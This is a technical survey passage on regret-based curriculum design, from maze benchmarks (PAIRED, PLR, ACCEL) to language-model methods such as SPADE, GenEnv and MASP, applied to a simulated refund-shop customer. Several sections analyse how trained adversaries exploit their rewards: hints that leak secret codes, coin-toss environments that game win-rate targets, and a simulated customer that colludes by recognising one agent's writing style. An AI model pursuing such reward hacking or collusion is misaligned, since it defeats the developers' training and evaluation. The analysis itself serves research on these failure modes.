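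The experiments used the standard maze, a maze with a key and a locked door, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto marked squares. The table gives the average success rate on hand-designed test tasks over eight training runs.

| Method | Score | Mazes | Mazes with a key | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | none | 76% | 52% | 0% |
| Sampling for Learnability | learnability | 88% | 68% | 2% |
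| PLR | positive value loss | 75% | 3% | 13% |
| PLR | maximum return | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| PLR | MNA | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| ACCEL | positive value loss | 87% | 45% | 16% |
| ACCEL | maximum return | 86% | 72% | 51% |
| ACCEL | MNA | 91% | 90% | 21% |
| DEGen | MNA | 96% | 93% | 49% |

The choice of score mattered little in ordinary mazes but a great deal when the test mazes required a key. Few random mazes need the key, and PLR with either of the older scores did worse than no selection. MNA raised PLR from 29% to 84%. PAIRED also did extremely badly here, probably because, as Mead and colleagues explain, its antagonist had not learned to use the key either.

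The ranking for ACCEL reversed in Sokoban, where the maximum-return score beat MNA by 51% to 21%. Most random Sokoban puzzles are impossible, because a single unreachable box makes a puzzle unsolvable. Mead and colleagues suggest that the maximum-return score works better when a large share of the solvable puzzles are already hard. ACCEL could also add or remove one box and its target square at a time, which gave it a natural way to increase the difficulty. Learnability almost certainly suffered from the shortage of solvable puzzles, because if nearly every candidate scores zero, choosing the highest-scoring ones is hardly better than choosing at random.

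When Mead and colleagues rewarded DEGen's adversary with positive value loss or the maximum-return score, the agents did no better than with random sampling, and usually worse. The same scores had been useful in ACCEL, which used them only to rank mazes produced by random edits. An adversary trained to maximise a score can learn to exploit errors in that score.

DEGen's advantage grew with the size of the maze. On 17×17 grids it scored 78% and PLR using MNA scored 77%, but on 21×21 grids DEGen scored 80% and PLR only 43%. DEGen took almost 26 hours per run, compared with about 7 for PLR and 6 for ACCEL.

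### Measuring how much the agent changes

*PACE* abandons the attempt to approximate regret and scores a task by how much it changes the agent. After an attempt, the program makes a trial update to the policy's parameters, from θ_old to θ_new, and computes

S = ‖θ_new − θ_old‖² / α,

where α is the size of the learning step. The justification is a short calculation. If the update follows the gradient g of the training objective on that task, then θ_new − θ_old = αg. To a first approximation, the objective improves by g · αg = α‖g‖², which equals S. The program then discards the trial update and stores the task if its score is high enough. *PACE* presents the derivation as motivation only, since real PPO updates do not follow the gradient exactly.

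On twelve test mazes, agents trained with this score succeeded in 83% of attempts on average, compared with 70% for PLR, 65% for both robust PLR and ACCEL, and 60% for random sampling. In mazes of 51×51 squares, they succeeded in 72% of attempts. These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because the researchers used the same twelve mazes to choose its settings.

They also tested it on Craftax, a survival game with a large random world, and again chose settings on the worlds used for evaluation. The average reward over twenty worlds was 31.2 for *PACE*, 27.7 for random sampling, and between 22.7 and 25.4 for the three replay methods. The summary statistics are less reliable because the text and table disagree. The interquartile mean for *PACE* is 0.694 in the text but 0.750 in the table, and the strongest competitor is robust PLR in the text but random sampling in the table.

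An impossible task can also get a high score on this measure. Suppose the value estimate predicts a return of 0.3 in a sealed maze and the agent gets a return of 0. PPO makes the agent's actions less likely because they did worse than predicted, and this changes the parameters. The squared distance is therefore positive, even though no policy could get a higher return. The score falls to zero only when the predictions are right and nothing else in the update, such as an entropy bonus, changes the policy.

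This matters more in *PACE* than in most maze experiments, because its random mazes contain about 74 walls on average. With that many walls, the goal is probably unreachable in a large share of them. The agents' success suggests that such mazes did not dominate the buffer, but *PACE* does not report how many stored mazes had a reachable goal.

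## Regret when the learners are language models

ACCEL and the other replay methods don't need an antagonist because PPO gives them a value estimate to compare with each attempt. Developers often train language models without a value estimate, since producing one would require a second network about as large as the model itself. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used alternative, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and training makes the attempts that beat the group's average more likely.

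Without a value estimate, the natural measure of regret is again the difference between two returns. Instead of a second learner, the source of the second return can be a stronger model, a lucky attempt or the same model with some help. The gap means something different in each case.

### Web pages with a difficulty budget

*Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* made the first move from mazes to text in 2021. Its agents were small networks, not large language models, but their tasks consisted of web pages and written instructions. An instruction might list a departure date and a destination airport. At each step the agent chose an element on the page and a field from the instruction to enter there.

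The adversary first chose the number of pages and then placed ready-made elements on them from a set of 40, including text boxes, menus and product carousels. Of these, 26 were "active", meaning that adding one also added a field to the instruction. The other 14 were mostly distractions. Because the elements were ready-made, the adversary could not build certain malformed pages, such as one with the label "First Name" above the username box.

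The adversary could also skip a placement, and Gur and colleagues used this option to control difficulty. To the usual objective they added the quantity

R^A · Σᵢ log π(skip at placement i),

which training tries to make as small as possible. R^A is the better agent's return, and the logarithm of a probability is never positive. When R^A is negative, the adversary reduces the total by skipping more often, which gives simpler pages. When R^A is positive, it does so by skipping less often. This budget depends on how well the better agent is doing and not on the gap between the agents.

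The original PAIRED failed to learn on these pages. Counting the better agent as the antagonist helped considerably, and the budget improved both versions. With both changes, agents succeeded on more than 80% of the easiest test tasks, which covered logging in, entering addresses and payment details, booking flights and shopping. They had not trained on any of the test sites. A competing method that made pages harder on a fixed schedule initially did better than the version without a budget, but then fell back. Gur and colleagues attribute the decline to the schedule, which ignored what the agents could do.

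### Four stand-ins for the antagonist

Applying PAIRED directly to language models would mean training a second copy of the model as the antagonist. Unlike PAIRED's networks, which start with random weights, the two copies would start with the same pretrained weights. Their expected returns would initially be equal on every task, so any early gap between their measured returns would be due to chance.

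The version in which the better agent counts as the antagonist still gives the adversary a training signal. If the verifier awards 1 or 0 and each copy succeeds with probability p, the copies get different results with probability 2p(1 − p). The adversary earns half a point when they do, so its expected reward is p(1 − p), which is learnability. The gap reflects a difference in skill only after training has made the copies diverge, and the developer has to store and train two large models to compute it.

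It is cheaper to let one model make several attempts and subtract the average return from the best. With n attempts, the expected gap is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − p.

The same formula gave the adversary's reward for an impossible customer when the verifier was unreliable. In that case p was the rate of false acceptance, but here the successes are real.

| Success rate | 2 attempts | 4 attempts | 16 attempts | Regret, if some policy always succeeds |
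|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With two attempts, the gap equals learnability, and with more attempts it approaches regret on any task the model sometimes solves. A positive gap means the model already solves the task sometimes, so GRPO has a success to reinforce. A task the model never solves earns no reward, even if it is solvable.

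*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a close relative of this rule in Absolute Zero Reasoner, a 2025 system by Zhao and colleagues. That system rewards the task proposer with one minus the solver's average success rate. If at least one attempt succeeds, the best return is 1, so this equals the best return minus the average. If every attempt fails, the formula gives the maximum reward, so such tasks need an exception.

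A stronger model with fixed weights can also take the antagonist's place. Autodata, a 2026 system by Kulikov and colleagues, builds training data offline and selects examples by the gap between a strong solver's results and a weak one's. If the verifier is reliable and both models have the same tools and information, the strong model's success shows that the task is possible, but not that the smaller model can learn it. If the strong model succeeds 90% of the time and the small one stays at 20%, the gap remains 0.7 however long training continues. Similarly, PAIRED's adversary could keep getting reward from easy tracks that the protagonist never learned to drive. Tasks that the strong model can't solve get no reward, so the small model eventually runs out of useful tasks.

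The remaining option is to compare the model with itself, with and without privileged information. G-Zero, by Huang and colleagues (2026), measures how much a hint changes the probability that a model assigns to its own unassisted answer. The measure does not depend on whether the change is an improvement, so a misleading hint could score as well as a helpful one. SPADE compares verified returns instead.

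### SPADE: playing with and without a hint

In SPADE (Self-Play in Adaptive Synthetic Executable Environments), co-written by Natasha Jaques, who also worked on PAIRED, a single language model is both adversary and protagonist. As the adversary, which Liu and colleagues call the Environment Designer, the model writes an environment, which is a Python program. As the protagonist, it interacts with that program through text.

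Each environment has two main functions. One sets up the situation, usually with some random details, and returns the opening message. The other takes the protagonist's action, updates the hidden state and returns a new message and a reward. A single environment can therefore produce many tasks, and it contains its own verifier. The adversary here also writes the rules, and can get them wrong, whereas PAIRED's maze adversary could only place objects on a grid with fixed rules.

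In the games version, the adversary receives two things before writing: a passage from a collection of 15,000 mathematics and science documents, and examples from a memory of up to 200 past environments, chosen to favour those with large gaps. At the start of training, a web post about a jointly owned car led to a game about a family dispute over a car loan. An environment from step 384 puts the protagonist in a laboratory where it has to heat, expand and cool a gas.

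Once the environment exists, a separate call to the same model reads the source code and writes a hint of a few sentences. The instructions ask for the key insight and the expected answer format, and forbid giving the exact answer. The protagonist never sees the code. It plays the environment 16 times with the hint and 16 times without, and the program computes

hint-based regret = R̄(e | h) − R̄(e),

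where R̄(e | h) is the average return on environment e with hint h, and R̄(e) is the average without it.

In one audio environment, the hint narrowed the protagonist's search range for a parameter, and its average return rose from 0.30 to 0.65. In another environment, the hint revealed almost the whole pattern of measurements to make, and the return rose from 0.00 to 1.00.

This design has three advantages over PAIRED's. The protagonist and antagonist share weights, so there is no second model to train, and the antagonist cannot get stuck while the protagonist improves. Subtracting one average from another also avoids the bias of best-minus-average scoring. As in PAIRED, an environment that neither learner can solve gives a gap of zero.

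### A reward for winning about half the time

Hint-based regret makes up only part of the reward that Liu and colleagues used in training. They replace negative gaps with zero, rescale the result and give it a weight of 0.4. The other 0.6 depends on the protagonist's win rate without the hint, w:

reward = 0.6 · D(w) + 0.4 · min(max(gap, 0) / 0.15, 1).

D(w) is 1 when the win rate is between 0.4 and 0.6 and decreases linearly outside that range. The published ramp width is 0.25, so D would reach zero at win rates of 0.15 and 0.85. The published regret scale is 0.15. Since the rescaled regret lies between 0 and 1, any gap of 0.15 or more presumably earns the full 0.4, and the formula above is based on that assumption.

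Liu and colleagues explain that the win-rate target controls difficulty, while regret is used to select the most teachable environments within the target range. Gur and colleagues had also added a term for absolute performance, because the gap alone did not keep their pages at a suitable level of difficulty.

The target also offers some protection against hints that supply missing information. Suppose the refund tool in the shop requires a seven-digit authorisation code that is fixed in the program and not revealed by any tool or message. A protagonist without the hint will practically never guess the code. If the hint includes it, despite the instruction not to reveal the answer, the protagonist always succeeds. The gap is then 1, the highest possible, although the task teaches nothing.

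The table shows the reward that this environment and five others would receive, assuming that returns are 1 or 0 and that the protagonist does not improve while the program measures its win rate.

| Environment | Win rate without hint | Win rate with hint | Gap | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate difficulty, hint suggests a good strategy | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Hard but learnable, hint suggests a good strategy | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
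| Impossible even with the hint | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Secret seven-digit code, hint gives it away | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Unstated choice of refund or exchange, hint gives it away | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Refund or exchange drawn at random for every play | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |

Under hint-based regret alone, the secret code environment would have the highest reward in the table. The win-rate target and the cap on the gap reduce its reward to 0.4, the same as that of a hard environment from which the protagonist could learn a lot.

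A reward of 0.4 can still encourage the adversary to write more environments with secret codes, because training compares each environment's reward with the average for the same skill. Early in the main run, the protagonist's win rate was between 20% and 80% in only 16% of environments. Even if all of those earned the full reward of 1 and the rest had no gap, the average reward would be at most about 0.26, which is below 0.4.

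The target does not protect against tasks where a guess has an even chance of being right. In the fifth row, the verifier accepts only an exchange, but the customer says nothing to rule out a refund. The protagonist wins half the time and the hint makes the right choice certain, so the adversary gets the maximum reward. The protagonist may learn to choose an exchange in this environment, but that will not help it with other customers.

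A hint cannot reveal the random details of a play, because the model writes one hint for the whole environment and each play draws new details. In the last row, no fixed hint can reveal the right choice, so the gap is zero apart from noise. But the win-rate target still gives the adversary 0.6, even though the outcome depends entirely on luck.

Noise adds to that reward because the floor at zero removes the negative chance differences that would otherwise cancel out the positive ones. If each side played 16 times and the true win rate were 0.5 with or without the hint, the regret term would average about 0.13 out of a possible 0.4.

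The smallest model's settings also weakened the protection against impossible environments. Later in that run, Liu and colleagues lowered the target range to 0.2–0.4. If the ramp width stayed at 0.25, a win rate of zero would give a D of 0.2, and an environment that nobody could solve would earn 0.12.

### Checks on generated environments

Before the protagonist trains on an environment, SPADE creates it, resets it and tries a few actions. If the code fails to load or crashes, SPADE discards the environment, and the adversary gets up to five attempts to write a replacement. Passing this test shows that the code runs, but not that the goal is reachable.

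In the tool-use version, the model writes environments closer to the refund shop. Each contains simulated tools, a database that the tools modify, and three to five user instructions that arrive one at a time. There are two further checks. The first resets each environment with several random seeds and rejects it if a success criterion always produces an error. In the second, a language model looks for instructions that the agent cannot complete, that are already complete at the start, or that require information the agent cannot get.

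The adversary's instructions also warn against these faults. In one example, a user asks for a visit "next week", but the verifier accepts only dates from 22 January 2024 onwards, a threshold the agent can only guess. The instructions tell the adversary to state every required value in the user's request or let the agent find it with a tool. Hints here are step-by-step plans, and the protagonist still has to look up the exact details. These measures should make missing information less common, but they rely on rules and a judge in addition to regret.

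The checks do not always test whether the agent did what the user asked. In an environment from step 392, the user first asks the agent to find all new, high-priority support tickets. The success criterion tests only whether the database contains exactly two such tickets. The request does not involve changing that number, so the step is either complete from the start or impossible to complete by doing what the user asks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that criteria sometimes omit details of an instruction, such as which account should pay an invoice.

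### What the equilibrium theorem assumes

Liu and colleagues also prove a result resembling PAIRED's. They consider an idealised game in which the adversary's reward is hint-based regret alone and the protagonist's is its return without hints. At every pure Nash equilibrium, the protagonist does as well as any available policy could on every valid environment. The proof makes three assumptions:

- The adversary produces only valid environments, which have consistent rules and a verifier that can score the result.
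- With the hint, every policy earns exactly what the best policy could earn without it.
- For every policy, there is another that earns the same returns without hints as the first earns with them, on all environments.

The second assumption makes the gap equal to true regret. Under the third assumption, the protagonist could switch to a policy with no regret on any environment, so at equilibrium it must have no regret on the environments the adversary produces. If it had regret on any other environment, the adversary would gain by producing that one instead.

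The second assumption is very strong. It fails when a model does not understand the hint, and it fails in the opposite direction when the hint reveals a secret. In the example with the authorisation code, the hinted return is 1, but a policy that guesses the code succeeds about once in ten million attempts. Together, the second and third assumptions also require a single policy that is optimal in every environment. Dennis and colleagues' first theorem had a similar premise.

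The proof treats hints as fixed, so it does not cover an adversary that learns to write more revealing ones. It also does not cover the reward used in training, which includes the win-rate target. Under that reward, the adversary could write only coin tosses and earn 0.6 from each. If the protagonist always failed every other environment without a hint, the adversary could earn at most 0.4 by switching to one of those. The protagonist could not improve its score on coin tosses, so neither role would gain by changing, even though the protagonist would be incompetent at everything else. Beukman and colleagues found the same kind of trap in their T-shaped mazes.

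### What SPADE achieved

Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters. They evaluated the games version on eight benchmarks that it had not trained on: two sets of competition mathematics problems, one each for science questions and programming, and four categories of procedurally generated reasoning puzzles. The largest model produced these averages:

| Training method | Average score |
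|---|---|
| No further training | 50.2 |
| Fixed set of 400 hand-built environments (RLVE) | 53.0 |
| Fixed set written in advance by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| SPADE | 58.3 |
| SPADE with a learning-potential reward | 55.9 |
| SPADE without the document collection | 53.5 |
| SPADE without the memory | 53.2 |
| SPADE without the memory or adversary training | 40.5 |

More than four fifths of SPADE's improvement over the untrained model came from the reasoning puzzles, where scores rose by 5.8 to 18.3 points. The science score rose by 5.4 points and the programming score by 4.1, while the two mathematics scores rose by 1.3 and 0.9. For each variant of SPADE, and for the GPT-5.5 set, Liu and colleagues report the checkpoint with the best average on these same benchmarks, so the absolute scores are probably somewhat inflated.

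The documents mattered because neither part of the adversary's reward encourages variety. Without them, the adversary wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row late in training. With them, its environments stayed varied throughout, even when Liu and colleagues removed the memory and stopped training the adversary.

During training, the share of physics environments whose opening message gave the relevant formula fell from 25% to 5%. Liu and colleagues present this as evidence that the environments became harder. Rewarding the gap would also tend to produce this drop, because the adversary can widen the gap by moving useful information from the opening message to the hint. Leaving out the formula gives the protagonist good practice if it can recall or work out the formula, but the same incentive would favour leaving out facts that the protagonist cannot discover.

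In the tool-use setting, the largest model improved by 5.7 points on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a benchmark for calling software functions, by 13.9 on ACEBench-Agent, which tests tasks with several steps, and by 3.6 on τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. These results show that training on generated environments helps, but they provide little evidence about the effect of using regret. Liu and colleagues took the comparison scores from the papers that introduced the other systems, which used different training data and sometimes different starting models. They did not train the same model on a fixed set of tool-use environments.

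### Regret or the win-rate target

The most direct evidence for hint-based regret is the comparison with learning potential, which scored 55.9 to SPADE's 58.3. Learning potential measures how far the win rate on an environment is from a slowly changing average for the same skill. If that average is near 50%, environments that the protagonist always wins and environments that it never wins are rated about equally high, even though neither gives GRPO a training signal.

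SPADE's reward included both regret and the win-rate target, and learning potential replaced both. The target might account for all of the 2.4-point difference, since it excludes the environments that learning potential can wrongly reward. None of the reported runs removed regret but kept the target.

Results from the smaller models suggest that the target accounted for much of the improvement. At 4 and 8 billion parameters, measured regret was below zero for long stretches, meaning that hints made the protagonist perform worse on average. The regret term gave no reward for any environment with a negative gap. Yet these models improved by 5.2 and 5.7 points, compared with 1.0 and 1.2 for the same models trained on fixed sets of environments they had written in advance. Reliable hints were evidently not necessary for much of the improvement, though regret could still have contributed, since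 some environments may have had positive gaps even when the average was negative.

Some evidence also favours regret. SPADE beat the hand-built environments by 1.6 points at 4 billion parameters, 1.7 at 8 billion and 5.3 at 30 billion, the only size at which measured regret stayed positive. This would be expected if regret becomes useful once a model can understand its own hints. However, the margin was wider at 30 billion partly because the hand-built environments lowered that model's mathematics scores by about four points. Larger models also write better programs, which could help with or without regret.

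Regret may also have helped through the memory, since the adversary varies past environments that had large gaps, much as ACCEL edits high-scoring mazes. Removing the memory lowered performance by 5.1 points, about twice the difference between the two rewards. But the memory also gives the adversary examples of complete environments that passed the checks, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of regret either.

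### GenEnv: aiming for a success rate without regret

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, dispense with the comparison altogether. One language model writes tasks and another attempts them, and the adversary's reward depends only on the success rate p̂:

reward = exp(−β(p̂ − 0.5)²).

The constant β determines how quickly the reward falls from its maximum as the success rate moves away from the 50% target. Guo and colleagues fine-tune the adversary only on its own tasks that have success rates within 0.1 of that target, giving more weight to tasks with higher rewards.

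They justify the target with a calculation about a simple reinforcement-learning update. If an attempt earns 1 or 0 and the update subtracts the expected reward p, the average squared difference is p(1 − p). Under an assumption that the rest of the update doesn't vary too much between successes and failures, the strength of the training signal is proportional to this quantity, up to constant factors. Since

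p(1 − p) = 1/4 − (p − 1/2)²,

ranking tasks by their distance from a 50% success rate gives the same order as ranking them by learnability.

The program has only an estimate of p, so it can rank two kinds of tasks wrongly. Guo and colleagues prove that the chance of a wrong ranking is at most 4 exp(−(2/9)d²n), where n is the smaller number of attempts on either kind and d is the difference between the two success rates' distances from the target. By this bound, about 490 attempts on each kind guarantee at most a 5% chance of confusing a success rate of 50% with one of 30%. The number actually needed is probably much lower, but a handful of attempts gives only a rough ranking.

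Both models in the main experiment started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The trained agent averaged 53.6 across five benchmarks covering tool use, question answering, planning and simulated household tasks, compared with 33.0 for the starting model. The agent's success rate on generated tasks began at 13.8% and, after reaching the target, stayed mostly between 40% and 60%.

GenEnv tests adaptive difficulty more cleanly than SPADE does. Its full method did 12.3% better than a control in which the adversary kept writing new tasks throughout training but was not itself trained. The full method also scored 0.458 on a validation set, slightly ahead of the 0.438 scored by an agent trained with about 3.3 times as much synthetic data, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had written in advance. An adversary can therefore produce useful training tasks by aiming for a success rate, without estimating how much reward a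 better policy would get.

But an agent can succeed 50% of the time even when half the tasks are impossible. GenEnv calculates the success rate over a batch of task variations, so five easy refunds and five refunds for orders that do not exist would earn the adversary the maximum reward. SPADE's target has a similar weakness, because the random details of one environment could make half of its tasks trivial and the other half impossible. Measuring the success rate separately for each task would fix this, since an impossible task would score 0% under a reliable verifier. However, guessing a coin toss would still look like an ideal task, because the agent would succeed half the time even though it has nothing to learn.

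## A simulated user as the adversary

SPADE and GenEnv generate whole tasks, but an adversary can also control only the user. In the refund shop, the tools, the database and the refund policy would stay as the developer built them, and the adversary would decide only who contacts the shop and what that person wants. PAIRED seems to suit this setup if two support agents can serve the same customer, just as two agents can attempt the same maze. Whether they face the same customer depends on how the adversary controls her.

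### From the maze to the refund shop

The parts of the game correspond as follows.

| Part of the game | Maze | Refund shop |
|---|---|---|
| Free parameters | Positions of the agent, the goal and the walls | The user specification: goal, facts, disclosure rules and temperament |
| Fixed for both learners | Rules of movement and time limit | Tools, refund policy, message limit and starting database |
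| What a learner observes | A 5×5 patch of the grid | The customer's messages and the results of its tool calls |
| Success | Reaching the goal | A final database that the verifier accepts |

Each conversation needs a fresh copy of the database. Otherwise, the protagonist might find that the antagonist had already refunded the kettle. Neither learner sees the specification, so each has to ask the customer what she wants.

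The verifier checks only the final database, so the gap can't reflect anything that happens only in the conversation. If both learners refund the kettle but the protagonist insults the customer first, the adversary gets no reward for exposing the protagonist's rudeness.

*CoVe* (2026), a method for training agents that use tools, includes instructions of this kind for a simulated retail customer. She should mention only part of what she needs at first, write short, colloquial messages, and correct the agent if it leaves something out. Once the agent has done everything, she should thank it and end the conversation. The instructions also let her adjust her requirements or compromise during the conversation. Real customers do this too, but it makes two learners harder to compare. If she accepts an exchange from one learner but insists on a refund from the other, the correct final database differs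 between the two conversations, and a verifier that accepts only one outcome will misjudge one of them.

### Three ways to control the customer

The adversary could write the specification and have a frozen model, whose weights never change, act it out (the "scripted" customer in the table). It could instead play the customer itself and write each message during the conversation (the "live" customer). Or it could change some details of a customer whom an agent has already served successfully (the "edited" customer).

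| Design | Equal for both learners | Can differ between them | What earns the adversary a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted customer | Specification, database and frozen model | The course of the conversation, and luck | A customer whom the antagonist serves better |
| Live customer | Goal, database and perhaps the first message | How the customer treats each learner | A customer whom the antagonist serves better, or who treats the antagonist better |
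| Edited customer | Specification, database and frozen model, with a goal that an agent has already met | The course of the conversation, and luck | A change that the antagonist copes with better |

### The scripted customer

The two learners' conversations with a scripted customer soon diverge. One learner might ask for the order number straight away while the other asks what is wrong with the kettle, and the frozen model will answer them differently. The learners can still be compared, just as two agents in a maze can be compared when they take different routes and see different squares. If the protagonist had asked the antagonist's questions, it would have received the same answers, apart from random variation, so the antagonist's success shows what the protagonist could have achieved.

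Luck matters more here than in a maze, though. The frozen model's replies are partly random, so it might omit a fact in one conversation or reveal too much in another. Using the same random numbers for both learners would help only until their first replies differed. The program therefore has to average over several conversations.

The adversary earns reward for goals and disclosure rules that lead the antagonist to do better than the protagonist. A customer who confuses two orders would be useful if the antagonist checks the product name and the protagonist doesn't. But the adversary could also write a customer who gives her order number only to an agent that uses the word "certainly". If the antagonist happens to say it often and the protagonist rarely does, the gap will be large. Both learners face the same rule, and the protagonist could close the gap by learning to say the word, but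 this would not make it better at serving other customers.

A developer can limit such rules by tying disclosure to what the agent asks. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, lists facts known to the user but not the agent as question-answer pairs. The simulated user decides whether the agent's question matches one on the list. An adversary could still choose which facts to list, but it could not make their disclosure depend on the agent's tone. SPADE's tool-use environments are even stricter because the adversary writes the user's instructions in advance.

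### The live customer

Suppose the adversary writes the customer's messages. Both conversations begin with the same complaint about a cracked kettle. Both learners correctly ask for the order number, but the antagonist writes, "Sorry to hear that! What's your order number?" and the protagonist writes, "Please provide your order number." The adversary gives the number to the antagonist, which issues the refund. It tells the protagonist that the customer is still looking for the email, and repeats this until the conversation reaches its message limit. The adversary receives a reward of 1, although the two learners are equally good at their job.

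This is the collusion that Dharna and colleagues described in a robot, but a conversation gives the adversary more clues to which learner it is facing, such as the length, punctuation and greeting of each reply. The adversary doesn't need to recognise the antagonist every time. Suppose 80% of the antagonist's first replies contain an exclamation mark, and 20% of the protagonist's do. A customer who cooperates only after seeing one will produce success rates of 0.8 and 0.2, a gap of 0.6.

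More generally, assume that both learners always succeed with a cooperative customer and always fail with an obstructive one. Let C be the set of first replies after which the customer cooperates, and let P_A(C) and P_P(C) be the probabilities that the antagonist and the protagonist write a reply in that set. The largest gap the adversary can create through recognition alone is

max over C of [ P_A(C) − P_P(C) ].

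This quantity is the total variation distance between the two learners' replies. It is 0 if they write exactly alike and 1 if the customer can always tell them apart. If she can wait for several replies before choosing whether to cooperate, the distance stays the same or grows, because she has more text to judge from.

Two copies of one language model start out identical, so the adversary can't tell them apart until training makes them differ. The protagonist may then pick up the antagonist's habits, such as using exclamation marks, because these now lead to refunds. But the adversary can switch to another difference, and the protagonist would then be learning a series of arbitrary cues that get a favourable response.

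This behaviour would be hard to forbid without also forbidding good simulation. A real customer may well become more helpful when an agent apologises or asks a sensible question. If the antagonist has learned to do so and the protagonist hasn't, the simulated customer should treat them differently. But the reward is the same whether the customer responds to better service or to a harmless quirk of style.

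Experiments with cooperative games show that this kind of reward readily teaches players to recognize their partners. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) wanted varied partners for training an agent to work with people. The basic approach trains each new pair of players to score well together and badly with players from earlier pairs, so the reward is one return minus another, much like PAIRED's gap. In a cooking game, one player might leave a plate in an odd place. Its own partner would pick up the plate, but a stranger would keep fetching onions, and the first player would then sabotage the meal. Sarkar and colleagues call such signals handshakes and report that players can use them to identify a partner as early as the second step.

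Their remedy, mixed-play, makes the signal unreliable. Some games begin with moves from both play with the partner and play with a stranger. At a random, unannounced point, the game switches to ordinary play with the partner, and the player earns its reward by cooperating from then on. A player that has seen a failed handshake can therefore no longer conclude that sabotage will be rewarded.

*ROTATE* (2025), which trains an agent to work with unfamiliar teammates, runs into the same problem with regret itself. Teammates that simply maximise the agent's regret may become incompetent and work against the agent. *ROTATE* therefore requires teammates to be competent in every situation that arises during training. If they only had to be competent from the start of the game, a teammate could steer the agent into a situation where the teammate stops being competent.

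Both remedies suggest a similar rule for the refund shop. The antagonist would sometimes take over a conversation the protagonist had begun, and the adversary would earn a reward if the customer then let the antagonist succeed. The adversary would lose that reward if the customer became obstructive as soon as they recognized the protagonist. However, Sarkar and colleagues tested their method only in games, and a customer who can read every message might notice the change of agent.

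Dennis and colleagues avoided recognition more simply in their hopper experiment, where the adversary chose its torques without seeing the robot. A push on a robot's joint can be useful practice even if it ignores what the robot is doing, but a customer's answer has to depend on the question. Under this restriction, a customer would send a fixed list of messages whatever the agent wrote, such as a complaint about the kettle, then her order number, then a thank-you. The comparison would be fair, but she could not answer a question that the adversary had failed to anticipate, so the learners would get little practice in asking questions.

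The scripted customer is a compromise between the two. The adversary fixes a specification before either learner sends a message, as it did with the torques, and a model that isn't rewarded based on the result writes the customer's replies.

### The edited customer

The adversary has less freedom if it starts from a customer whom an agent has already served. It might make the customer with the cracked kettle angrier, have her give the wrong order number first, or have her wait to give the number until the agent asks. Her goal and the outcome that the verifier accepts stay the same, and both learners serve the same altered customer.

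*AppWorld-UL* shows how to make such changes systematically. It starts with a complete task that an agent can carry out alone, then moves some of the information from the task to the simulated user, where the agent can get it by asking. The program has an exact record of what it removed, so it can also check whether the agent asked for all of it. A developer could add this check to the verifier's score, so that the adversary would also be rewarded for customers who expose an agent that guesses instead of asking.

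Sharma and colleagues also start from existing customers, but their adversary looks for the worst case against a single agent rather than a gap between two learners.

The adversary has fewer ways to widen the gap here than with a scripted customer. It can't gain by inventing a new goal, only by finding a change that hurts the protagonist more than the antagonist. That makes each reward easier to interpret, since the developer can compare the edited customer with the original and see what caused the trouble. The drawback is less variety. If all the original customers want refunds, the adversary cannot discover that the protagonist handles address changes badly. Somebody also has to supply the originals and evidence that an agent can serve them, and, as with ACCEL's mazes, that evidence may no longer hold after an edit.

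### What one round would cost

Suppose the adversary writes 24 customers in each round and each learner has 16 conversations with every customer. The round then takes 24 × 16 × 2 = 768 conversations. If each side writes eight messages per conversation, the models produce 12,288 messages, half of them from the customer. The adversary gets only 24 rewards to learn from.

The protagonist would need its 384 conversations for its own training even if the gap were not used. Using the gap adds the antagonist's 384 conversations and, unless a fixed model or a hinted copy serves as the antagonist, a second large model to train.

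The total is large but not extraordinary. *MIMESIS* trained a 9-billion-parameter simulator by reinforcement learning, using 512 attempts for each of 500 updates, although some of those attempts may have been single replies.

Even with sixteen conversations per learner, the estimate is still rough. If both learners succeed half the time, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 0.18. If they were equally good with all 24 customers, the largest gap measured in the round would still average about 0.34 by chance. This matters most if the developer reuses the customers with the largest gaps, as ACCEL does with mazes. Halving the standard error would take four times as many conversations, or 3,072 per round.

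### A simulator that earns rewards for resistance

Most existing user simulators are rewarded in other ways. The one closest to a hostile customer comes from *Stop Training Against Soft Users* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026). The paper introduced MASP (Mentalized Adversarial Self-Play), which trains a dialogue system and a simulated user against each other. The system has a goal, such as persuading the user to donate to charity, and the user learns to resist.

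To measure resistance, a separate model reads the conversation and describes the user's current beliefs, desires and intentions in words. It also gives scores for receptivity, commitment and mood. The program turns this description into a vector and calculates how far the user has moved from her starting state towards a target state, in this case that of someone who intends to donate. In each turn, the simulated user's reward is

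−w₁ · (progress towards the target) + w₂ · q,

where w₁ and w₂ are fixed weights. The rationality score q is 1 if a language-model judge finds the reply rational given the user's state, −1 if it doesn't, and 0 if the judge gives no usable answer. Training alternates between the two sides, with one frozen while the other learns.

The first term is a minimax reward, since the user gains whenever the system makes less progress. The second is supposed to stop her from refusing everything, but a refusal can be rational and still leave the system no way to succeed. In the refund shop, a customer might refuse to give her order number because she suspects a scam. If the judge accepts that reason, she earns the full rationality score while the system makes no progress towards a refund. Under PAIRED, this customer would earn the adversary nothing unless the antagonist won her trust.

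MASP has only one dialogue system, so it can't compute the gap between two learners. Adding a second would introduce the recognition problem, because the simulated user reads the conversation and writes each message itself.

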